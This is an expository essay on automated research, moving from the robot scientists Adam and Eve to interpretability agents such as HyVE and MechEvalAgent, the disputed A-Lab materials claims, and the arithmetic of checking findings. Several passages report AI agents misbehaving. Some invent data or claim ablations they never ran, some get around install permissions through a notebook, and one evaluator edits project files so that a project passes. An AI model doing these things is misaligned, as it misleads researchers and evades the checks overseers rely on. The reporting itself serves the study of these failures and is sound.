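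Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 that were new to biology. Six others already had good support in published literature that was missing from Adam's database. Of the remaining two, one had only weak evidence and the other was probably wrong. For the transaminase, the researchers tested the three genes' proteins by hand, and the results supported all three hypotheses.

The probable mistake was Adam's identification of BCY1 as the gene for the enzyme glutaminase. All 11 molecules expected to affect a strain without glutaminase did affect the strain without BCY1, and the chance of such a result from random labels was below 1 in 10,000. But other experiments had shown that BCY1 helps to regulate enzymes, which may be enough to explain the growth differences. Adam's model of metabolism contained no regulation, so the robot's hypotheses could not include this explanation,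 and repeating the same test would only have increased the apparent support for its original identification.

People wrote the model, decided to study orphan enzymes, and designed the procedure for forming hypotheses, the type of experiment and the statistical test. After that, the cycle needed no human ideas, but it did need a technician. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King wrote that Adam's hardware and software often broke down, and that nobody could set it up and come back several weeks later for the conclusions. Two years after the results were published, he knew of no outside group that had tried to reproduce them.

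His group's next robot, Eve, applied the same kind of loop to drug screening. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* notes that Eve found new drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, a parasite that causes malaria.

### Choosing the next experiment

King's group had also worked on how to choose which experiment to run first. Before Adam, they had a partly automated robot rediscover the known functions of eight genes that yeast uses to make certain amino acids. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot could add any one or two of nine molecules to each of eight strains, which made 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, and the molecules ranged in price from 10 to 9,375 units.

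The robot chose experiments by their expected cost, which Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, explain. Let H be the set of hypotheses still in play. The expected cost of getting down to one is

EC(H) = min over e of [ C(e) + p(e) × EC(H₊) + (1 − p(e)) × EC(H₋) ].

Here C(e) is the cost of experiment e, and p(e) is the probability that its result is positive. H₊ and H₋ are the hypotheses that would remain after a positive and a negative result, respectively. Once only one hypothesis is left, the remaining cost is zero.

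Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely. Some tests cost £10 and check a single hypothesis, while others cost £12 and rule out half of the remaining hypotheses. Always picking the cheaper test costs about £44 on average and can take up to seven tests. Halving three times costs £36. The best plan is to halve twice and then use a £10 test to decide between the last two, which costs £34. An exact calculation for a real problem would have to consider every possible sequence of experiments, so the robot used an approximation.

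*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that the robot was competitive with people at choosing experiments. The robot's choices cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Adam later repeated the task with full automation and did slightly better.

The method needs a list of rival hypotheses that includes the right one. The researchers could ensure this in the rediscovery task, where they knew the answers, but not with BCY1. Even with an incomplete list, though, the experimenter has to ask which results would favour one hypothesis over another. King observed that human scientists tend to consider one hypothesis at a time, and many of today's research agents do the same.

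### Why networks are easier to study than yeast

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan (2025) called interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. Its experiments run in software and need only a model and some computing power. Many of its claims are causal, so an agent can test them by ablation, and good toolkits already exist.

Adam's yeast experiments took days and measured only how much light came through a culture. Adam needed 24 copies of each combination because growth varies from one well to the next. By contrast, a program that studies a neural network can read any activation, change one while leaving everything else as it was, then undo the change and try another, all within seconds on a small model.

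Redundancy causes trouble in both fields, however. Of Adam's 20 genes, 14 had close relatives elsewhere in the yeast genome. A related gene can partly do the job of a missing one, which probably helps explain why decades of research had missed these genes' functions. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when other heads compensated for the loss of the Name Movers. Removing several components at once can reveal such backups. In a network, this takes one more line of code, but King's colleagues had to construct yeast strains without two of the transaminase genes by hand, and one of the combinations was lethal.

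### From pruning circuits to finding features

Researchers first automated the search for circuits. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and his colleagues introduced ACDC, which starts with all the connections between a model's components, intervenes on them, and removes those that make little difference to the task. Later methods estimate the importance of many connections at once and run much faster. These methods increasingly automate finding a circuit, but people still have to explain what its parts do, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). For example, ACDC could list the attention heads in a circuit, but a person would have to work out that one of them copies names.

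MAIA, an agent from 2024, tried to explain neurons in vision models by generating and editing images to see which changes affected a neuron's activation. The researcher still had to tell such a system which neuron to study. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tried to automate that choice as well, with one agent that finds features in a language model and another that explains them.

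The finding agent takes groups of prompts, such as Spanish texts and texts in other languages, and records how strongly each feature responds to each prompt. It keeps features that respond much more to one group, corrects for the number of comparisons, and has a language model screen the remaining features. Only 0.2–4% of the initial candidates pass the screening. The explaining agent then proposes several labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, measures the activations, scores the label in seven ways, and revises it.

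One feature's original label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the agent found that the feature responded to informal French. All four revised labels mentioned French and scored better than the original.

The overall results are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But they compared each original with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The figures for Gemini and Claude are close to this, and the one for GPT-4o mini is well below it. A fair test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new texts.

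The two agents also carried out a small safety investigation from start to finish. When asked for features related to explosives, the finding agent returned candidates that separated hazardous prompts from harmless ones. Subtracting the best candidate's direction from the activations made the model stop refusing a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered ordinary questions. This is good causal evidence for that feature, though it comes from very few prompts. A person also chose the subject, and the finding agent can't start without prompts sorted into groups.

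### HyVE and circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) to explain circuits that someone has already located. To mark its answers, they needed circuits whose workings they knew, so they used 84 small transformers from an earlier benchmark. The benchmark's developers had turned short programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching into transformers. They then retrained each transformer so that its weights looked more like an ordinary model's while each component kept its role in the program. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components back to the steps they carry out and described each one by hand. They left out the indirect-object task because an agent might have memorized the published answer.

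HyVE studies one component at a time. It first writes a plan for observing the component, writes and runs the code, and summarizes the results. Then it states a hypothesis and plans a causal intervention to test it. If the results refute the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. After studying all the components, it gives each one a role tag and a description, and infers what the whole circuit does.

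One of the models reads a list of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For c, x, a, the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit has two components, an MLP in the first layer and an attention head in the second.

HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, began by comparing the MLP's outputs for different letters. The outputs for "x" were about 2.65 units away from the rest, which differed from each other by less than 0.1. HyVE hypothesized that the MLP detects whether a letter is "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and then did the reverse. If the hypothesis was right, the model would behave as if the letter had changed. The two replacements produced 97% and 99% of a complete change, so HyVE accepted the hypothesis, which was correct.

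An agent correctly described the attention head as collecting the "x" signals from earlier positions, but wrongly added that it attends mostly to the positions with an "x". The head attends equally to every position so far. For the input c, x, a, it therefore averages the signals 0, 1 and 0, which gives 1/3. If it attended only to the "x", the average would be 1.

The plan was to ablate this head and see whether the running fraction got worse. It would get worse under either description, so ablation could show that the head mattered but not how it worked. Looking at the attention weights would have been enough to tell which description was correct. An agent that had written down both possibilities, as King's robot had to, would have had a good reason to check the weights.

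Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. In the table, description quality is the average score for the written descriptions, with 1 for correct and 0.5 for partly correct. Two language models judged each description, and the lower score counted. Task accuracy is how often HyVE worked out what the whole circuit does. The last column comes from human ratings of the test plans for 17 components.

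| Model | Role tags correct | Description quality | Task accuracy | Code runs without errors | Quality of test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The role tags are easy to guess. There are only five, and MLPs and attention heads never share one. A rule that called every MLP a "mapper", which transforms each position separately, and every attention head an "aggregator", which summarizes several positions, would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Claude was right for 79%, which is better, but not by a huge margin.

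Task accuracy has a similar weakness because HyVE is also given examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and a few examples could be enough to work out what a circuit computes without learning anything about how. Khan and colleagues gave the same information about 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the model.

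This leaves the descriptions as the best measure of whether HyVE understood the components, and no model scored above 0.59 on them. The hypotheses were usually reasonable. One team member checked the hypotheses for 17 components and judged that, for each of the three commercial models, 94% followed fully from what the agent had observed. More went wrong during validation. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs failed, often because of mistakes with array shapes or with the extra marker at the start of each text. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were often indirect or incomplete.

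Removing the validation step lowered Claude's description quality only from 0.58 to 0.51, and GPT-5.4's from 0.46 to 0.45. The agents' first guesses were therefore almost as good as their tested conclusions. Khan and colleagues reasonably argue that an untested guess shouldn't count as a mechanistic explanation even if it turns out to be right. But the result also means that the tests the agents designed and ran corrected few mistakes.

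Coding errors will probably become rarer as models improve, and HyVE already costs only $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit with the commercial models. Harder circuits may be more of a problem, since the benchmark's circuits average fewer than two components. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses or seems to use to add three numbers. Claude got eight descriptions right and two partly right, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for its causes.

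Validation can correct a mistaken hypothesis, as it did in Claude's work on one of the attention heads. The head attended to the third number, so Claude hypothesized that it was the main route by which that number reached the end of the prompt. Ablating the head had no effect on accuracy. Claude then proposed that it was a backup and ablated it together with two other heads that carried the same number. Accuracy fell significantly further than when only the other two were ablated. Ablating this head alone would not have revealed its role, just as single deletions had probably hidden the roles of the yeast genes that Adam studied.

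### Looking for one feature among 131,072

HyVE receives a circuit and has to explain it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite task, in which an agent receives a concept and has to find the feature that represents it. The 20 tasks cover concepts such as Portuguese, cats, tax filings and descriptions of medical symptoms. For each, the agent searches an SAE dictionary of 131,072 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model. The agent writes its own texts, sees which features they activate, compares candidates and submits one.

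Each submission gets three scores. Rank depends on how high the feature comes in the dictionary when the texts are about the concept. If its average position is r, and that of a reference feature chosen by people is r₀, the score is 200r₀/(r + r₀), so matching the reference gives 100. Activation measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from similar texts that aren't. Steering measures how much more the model's output expresses the concept when a program adds the feature's direction to the activations. Ten agents did every task three times, with these best averages:

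| Score | Best agent | Reference features |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| Activation | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 85.6 |

The top three agents' overall scores were within a point of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. All of them were good at finding features that respond to the right texts and much worse at finding ones that change what the model writes.

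The agents couldn't try steering before they submitted, because their tool reported only activations. The low steering scores therefore show that the agents couldn't predict a feature's effects from the texts that activate it. This is also hard for people, as the feature related to reputation showed. An agent that could steer with its five best candidates might do much better. The reference features also had an advantage, since the people who chose most of them had checked them on the same texts the benchmark uses for scoring.

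The Rank score is also debatable. GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature for Portuguese that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the reference feature (88.8 against 85.0). But its average position was about 643, compared with 13 for the reference, so it scored only 4 for Rank. Sol's feature would still be a good choice for someone who wants a model to write Portuguese.

Some of the mistakes were clearly the agents' own. Two agents ran the right experiment and then disregarded the result. In one Portuguese run, Claude Opus 5 wrote test sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that had a higher activation on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for medical symptoms, wrote a patient history that mentioned none. Its feature responded very strongly to this text, so the agent should have concluded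 that the feature was detecting the format of clinical documents. Instead, the agent dismissed the result as negligible in its report.

The agents could also test their candidate features well. Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats, then tried it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature responded to those too, so the agent concluded that it was detecting the letters "cat" and chose a better one. Testing more texts didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 tried about 39 per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, which finished sixth, tried 83.

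### Agents that are too optimistic

*You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes Goodfire's daily use of research agents. The biggest practical lesson was to give agents an interactive notebook, where they can load a model once and then run small pieces of code. An agent that writes complete scripts has to reload everything after each trivial error, and it tends to leave behind a confusing pile of nearly identical files. But notebooks need their own security checks. When permission settings blocked agents from installing software, some noticed that they could run the same command through the notebook.

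The agents produced some real findings. Goodfire gave one agent an SAE, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and a model trained on DNA, and asked it to find interesting features. It found a feature for the genes that encode ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found this feature and described it in a paper. Agents' broad knowledge helps with this kind of task, because a machine-learning specialist might not notice that three short DNA sequences a model reacts to are the signals that end a protein.

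The main problem was that agents were too quick to report success. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might invent data showing the expected trend. Others called an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal", although random guessing scores about 0.5 when half the examples are positive. Others accepted 100% accuracy that came from a bug. Chenhao Tan found similar problems, including agents that said they had run ablations when their code contained none.

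Adam could not have made these mistakes, because its designers had fixed the statistical test before it ran any experiments. A language-model agent often chooses the test, writes the code, and decides what the result means. This flexibility lets it study many more kinds of question, but also gives it many chances to reach an unjustified positive result. HyVE removes some of these chances by having the agent write down beforehand which outcome would refute its hypothesis.

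Goodfire also uses a second agent to criticize the first one's work, sometimes while the experiment is still running. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. The company runs several agents on the same question and treats agreement between them as a form of replication, though agents built on the same model may agree because they make the same mistake. Even with these measures, Goodfire found that the number of experiments its agents could usefully run was limited mainly by the time people needed to check the results.

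## Checking whether a machine-made explanation is true

Researchers who lack time to check explanations can automate the checks as well, but an automated check that misses one kind of mistake can approve it dozens of times before anyone notices. In materials science, researchers took more than two years to settle even part of an argument about what one automated laboratory had made in 17 days.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

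The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes solid compounds from powders. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them, grind up the product and measure it with X-rays, while software chooses the recipes and interprets the measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, and had no entry in the main database of known structures.

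The lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which depend on the arrangement of its atoms, so its pattern of peaks helps identify it. A neural network trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known materials that share elements with it estimated what each sample contained. Another program then used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the sample, the lab stopped looking for a better recipe.

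Chemists at Princeton and University College London examined 43 claimed compounds, including two that had needed human help, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They found significant problems with 42 and concluded that none of the 43 was new. In half of the cases that the lab counted as full successes, the calculated pattern fitted too badly to prove anything. In two thirds of these cases, the lab had probably made a known material that closely resembles the target. Many cases had both problems.

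The resemblance comes from disorder: the Materials Project gives every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random. The target MgTi₂NiO₆, for example, has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, and chemists already knew a version in which the two metals share them. Five of the supposedly new compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. X-ray patterns of ordered and disordered versions can be almost identical. For another target, the main sign of the ordered version would have been a peak at 9.3°, but the lab's scans started at 10°.

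Leeman and colleagues concluded that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable. The program minimized the difference between the calculated and measured patterns, which tests whether the target fits. To claim a new material, a chemist also has to show that the target fits better than the known materials that could have formed instead. A single fit score can't show this, because some peaks matter much more than others. A small missing peak can refute the claim that two metals occupy separate positions, while an extra peak of the same size may come from a harmless impurity. Chemists can tell which peaks matter because they have the rival explanations in mind.

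In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in January, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty and explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the patterns by hand. They upheld 36 of 40 reported successes, called the other four inconclusive, and dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The retitled paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, says that this time they checked whether any known material could explain the peaks as well as the target did.

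The lab's official record is now 36 successes out of 57, whereas Leeman and colleagues accepted at most 3 out of 58. The counts differ partly because Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material that the lab failed to recognize. The lab may be quite good at making compounds with the right composition and basic structure. But the original paper attracted attention because the materials were supposed to be new, and that claim did not hold up. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, reports that prediction tools still often misclassify known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

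### Many explanations that fit equally well

Interpretability agents can also neglect rival explanations. HyVE planned to test its description of an attention head with an ablation that could not have distinguished it from a similar but wrong description. In a tiny network, researchers can count how many wrong descriptions would pass the usual tests by trying them all, but nobody can do this in a large model.

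Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and see whether either check is positive. Both methods always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ. For example, when both inputs are 1, the first method's check for at least one 1 is positive, while both of the second method's checks are negative. Someone explaining the network would want to know which method it uses.

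The team first used Wang and colleagues' method of finding a circuit and then interpreting its parts. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they counted how many ways its neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistent with the activations. The average was about 536, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

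They then searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out each step. In a perfect match, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the neurons. This is a demanding causal test, and many researchers would regard a perfect score on it as excellent evidence. The search produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

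These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since two circuits that differ only by an unnecessary neuron count as two. Even so, Méloux and colleagues judged most of the explanations incompatible. The median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one explanation. The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

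Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many tasks with the same neurons. Preferring simple explanations helped less. It didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different algorithm only because it needs one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and give causal grounds for leaving out any component. They did not measure how many explanations this would eliminate.

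Better test cases should help too. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways to tell rival explanations apart. A researcher studying a language model can write as many new prompts as she likes, and the most useful are those for which the remaining explanations predict different results. Nainani and colleagues found such a prompt by mentioning Mary twice.

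Not everyone needs a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to control a model could likewise accept any explanation that predicts the effects of her interventions. But if an agent gives her one explanation, she should know whether the agent tried any others, because two explanations that fit every test so far may predict different effects for the next change she makes.

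### Comparing agents with published answers

A common way to evaluate an agent is to give it a problem that people have already solved and compare the answers. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published circuits and then examined what the comparison had measured. The circuits had 8 to 64 components and came from models ranging from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. Two of them, in different models, handled the task with Mary and John, and another tracked which object was in which box.

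The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which translates a component's output into the words it makes more likely. In each round, it wrote three to five hypotheses before choosing its next experiments. In total, it made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component in each run. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judged which published description each one matched.

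For comparison, the team gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked it to interpret them in one go. This version did about as well as the agent, which gained no consistent advantage from designing its own experiments. Both agreed with the published descriptions fairly often, but not consistently. Some of the agent's experiments were sensible, such as replacing Mary and John with a company and a client to see whether a head responded to grammar or to people. But the scores depended only on the final descriptions, so they didn't reflect how well the agent had tested its answers.

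The published answers were also not reliable enough to serve as an answer key. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label isn't simply false, since 42% is probably far above chance and the head might behave more regularly on the sentences in the original study. But a judge that treats the label as the correct answer will penalize an agent for noticing that the head often attends more to other tokens.

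Claude also already knew one of the answers. When the team asked about the circuit for Mary and John, it listed the classes of heads, what they do and many of the individual heads without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the circuit too. Claude had not mentioned this knowledge while working on the task, and it rarely used the published terms, so readers of its reports had little reason to suspect this. Despite knowing the circuit, it still gave imperfect answers. On the task with the boxes, Claude did not claim to know the published findings but could guess an algorithm much like the one in the paper.

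To find out how far Claude relied on the experiments, the team gradually scrambled their results. They replaced each one with

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled.

The noise level, α, runs from 0, where the data are intact, to 1, where only noise remains. Accuracy changed little at lower levels and fell substantially above 0.7. If Claude had been working from memory alone, adding noise would have made no difference, so it must have been using the data.

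Claude's resistance to moderate noise is harder to interpret. Suppose the original result gives Mary a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that probability to a random word. At α = 0.6, Mary still has 0.36 and the random word has 0.54. Over ten prompts, the right name would stay near the top while the random words changed, so a careful reader could still see the pattern. Claude may have noticed this pattern or filled the gaps from memory. Renumbering the heads would be a cleaner test, because an agent that relied on memory would assign the published roles to the wrong heads.

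Haklay and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The team separately exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it writes, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The average of the two changes is the distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

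(b − a) / max(a, b).

This is close to 1 if the head's group is tight and well separated from the others, and negative if the head is closer to another group than to its own. The team calculated average scores for five of the six tasks:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
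| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, so the measure seems to detect something real. Both automated systems also beat random grouping. The agent was furthest behind the published groups on the boxes task, which has by far the largest circuit. Scores varied a lot between runs, and on acronyms the best run of each system reached 0.30, well above the published grouping. A researcher without an answer key could therefore run a system several times and keep the highest-scoring grouping.

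However, a high score does not guarantee a good explanation. The measure only tests which heads belong together, so a system could group them perfectly but describe every group wrongly. The measure could also underrate a correct group. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but read information in different formats, so swapping their weights would damage the model. In Pythia-160M, the scores were almost unrelated to how closely a system's groups matched the published ones.

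### An agent that reruns the work

Another approach is to check how an agent reached its answer. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that reviewers usually read a paper without running its code. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, receives the plan, code, data and report of an interpretability project and works through a three-part checklist. For coherence, it checks whether the code carries out the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. For reproducibility, it reruns the analysis without seeing the report, and a separate agent compares the old and new results. For generalizability, it checks whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

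The team tried MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. In ten, a research agent replicated published work, and in another ten, an agent explored an open question. People wrote the other ten. Three human experts from the team applied the same checklists, with one expert per project.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Many of the failures were mundane, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and the human-written projects had them too. Others undermined the conclusions. One agent, replicating the study of Mary and John, wrote that its evidence strongly supported its circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. In another project, ablating the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as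 ablating random components. A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it reran the analysis, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. Versions that could not run the code, or could read only the report, averaged about 45%. This is good evidence that an AI reviewer needs to run the code.

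The experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, so the experts found 57% of the 118 problems the agent found. If they also found 57% of the problems the agent missed, the 20 that only they found imply about 15 more that nobody found. The real number is probably higher, because problems that are hard for people to spot are likely to be hard for the agent too.

Some of the 51 extra problems are debatable. The team ran the evaluator three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, which catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. Some disagreements were only about whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. But MechEvalAgent was also right in some cases where the experts were wrong. For example, the experts criticized one agent for switching to a different model without justification, but the code showed that it switched only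 if the first model failed to load.

The experts noticed a misleading number that MechEvalAgent had missed. An agent studying how models handle multilingual instructions had reported a score of +0.13 for one neuron as if it covered the whole task, but the score came from translation alone. The experts were also stricter about generalizability. For large models, MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only whether the early layers played a broadly similar role in another model, which the experts considered too vague to show that a finding transfers. This was the most difficult part of the checklist to apply, and human reviewers disagree with each other about it, as co-author Chenhao Tan observed in his talk.

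MechEvalAgent had some of the same faults as the agents it was checking. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, and it played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. The team then restricted its access to the files and tracked any changes. Tan said they did not know how to evaluate the evaluator. Planting known errors in sound projects and counting how many MechEvalAgent finds would be a useful start, but would only test it on the kinds of error people think to plant.

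### Ten thousand hypotheses

Research agents can test far more ideas than people can, which makes errors in the tests more harmful. Suppose agents test 10,000 hypotheses about a model, and 2% of them are true. The test detects 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones, so 160 true hypotheses and 490 false ones pass. About three quarters of the positive results are therefore wrong, even though the test meets ordinary scientific standards.

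In general, if a share π of the hypotheses is true, the power is p and the false-positive rate is f, the share of positive results that are true is

πp / (πp + (1 − π)f).

A second test with the same error rates improves matters greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Now suppose instead that the two tests share a flaw that lets half of the false hypotheses through again:

| | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share true |
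|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| After an independent second test | 128 | about 25 | 84% |
| After a second test with a shared flaw | 128 | 245 | 34% |

The flawed second test takes as much work as the independent one and rejects as many true hypotheses, but leaves ten times as many false ones. Running it a third time might not help. The A-Lab could have repeated its X-ray scans indefinitely without finding a peak at 9.3°, since every scan began at 10°. For the same reason, a replication by a second agent built on the same language model should count for less than one that uses different data and a different method. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights can also catch mistakes that an ordinary replication would repeat.

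The 5% false-positive rate also holds only if the agent chooses its analysis in advance. If it tries five independent analyses and reports the best one, the chance that a false hypothesis passes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Roughly 2,200 false hypotheses would then pass the first stage. Even if all 200 true ones also passed, 92% of the positive results would be wrong.

Choosing better hypotheses has the opposite effect. If 20% of the 10,000 were true, 1,600 true and 400 false ones would pass the first test, and 80% of the positive results would be right. A laboratory with good judgment about what to test can therefore use weaker checks. Models have done poorly at judging research proposals, which is a reason to expect that automated laboratories will need stronger checks.

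### Review becomes the slow step

The human reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. At that rate, one person would need 1,430 hours, or about 36 working weeks, to check the 650 hypotheses that passed the first test. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on projects by agents and about an hour on projects by people, and many copies could run in parallel. But someone would still have to read its reports and decide which objections mattered.

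A simple calculation shows how much slow checking can hold back the rest of the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents learn to do 60 days' worth of the work 20 times faster. The other 40 days, which include the checking, stay as they are. The project now takes 60/20 + 40 = 43 days, so it is about 2.3 times faster overall. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the overall speed-up is

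1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would take 40 days, only 2.5 times faster than before. With the agents at their current speed, if people did the remaining 40 days of work in 20, the project would take 23 days, which is 4.3 times faster than before. At this stage, a modest improvement in checking would save more time than any further improvement in the agents' speed.

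The calculation covers a single project, but a laboratory that uses its agents to start more projects will also accumulate results nobody has had time to check. People who build research agents have already described this problem. Tan said in 2025 that the bottleneck in automated interpretability had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Reviewers were busy even before agents started writing papers. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, according to Bai and colleagues.

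People who can't check every finding can check a random sample. If someone audits 50 of the 650 findings, which takes about 110 hours, and 12 turn out to be true, the share of true findings in the whole batch is probably between 12% and 36%. This result shows that the batch needs another test, preferably of a different kind, before anyone builds on it, though it doesn't identify the other true findings. An audit also requires agreement on what counts as a true finding. After people had examined the A-Lab's X-ray patterns by hand, one group of experts accepted at most 3 successes and the other accepted 36.

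## Turning many findings into a theory

Suppose a laboratory checks all 650 of its agents' findings about a model and throws out the false ones, so that it has a list of true findings but still no theory. A theory would derive many of the remaining findings from a few principles and predict others that nobody had looked for. Interpretability has few such theories, and one of the best developed is about a tiny network that adds whole numbers.

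### Adding numbers on a circle

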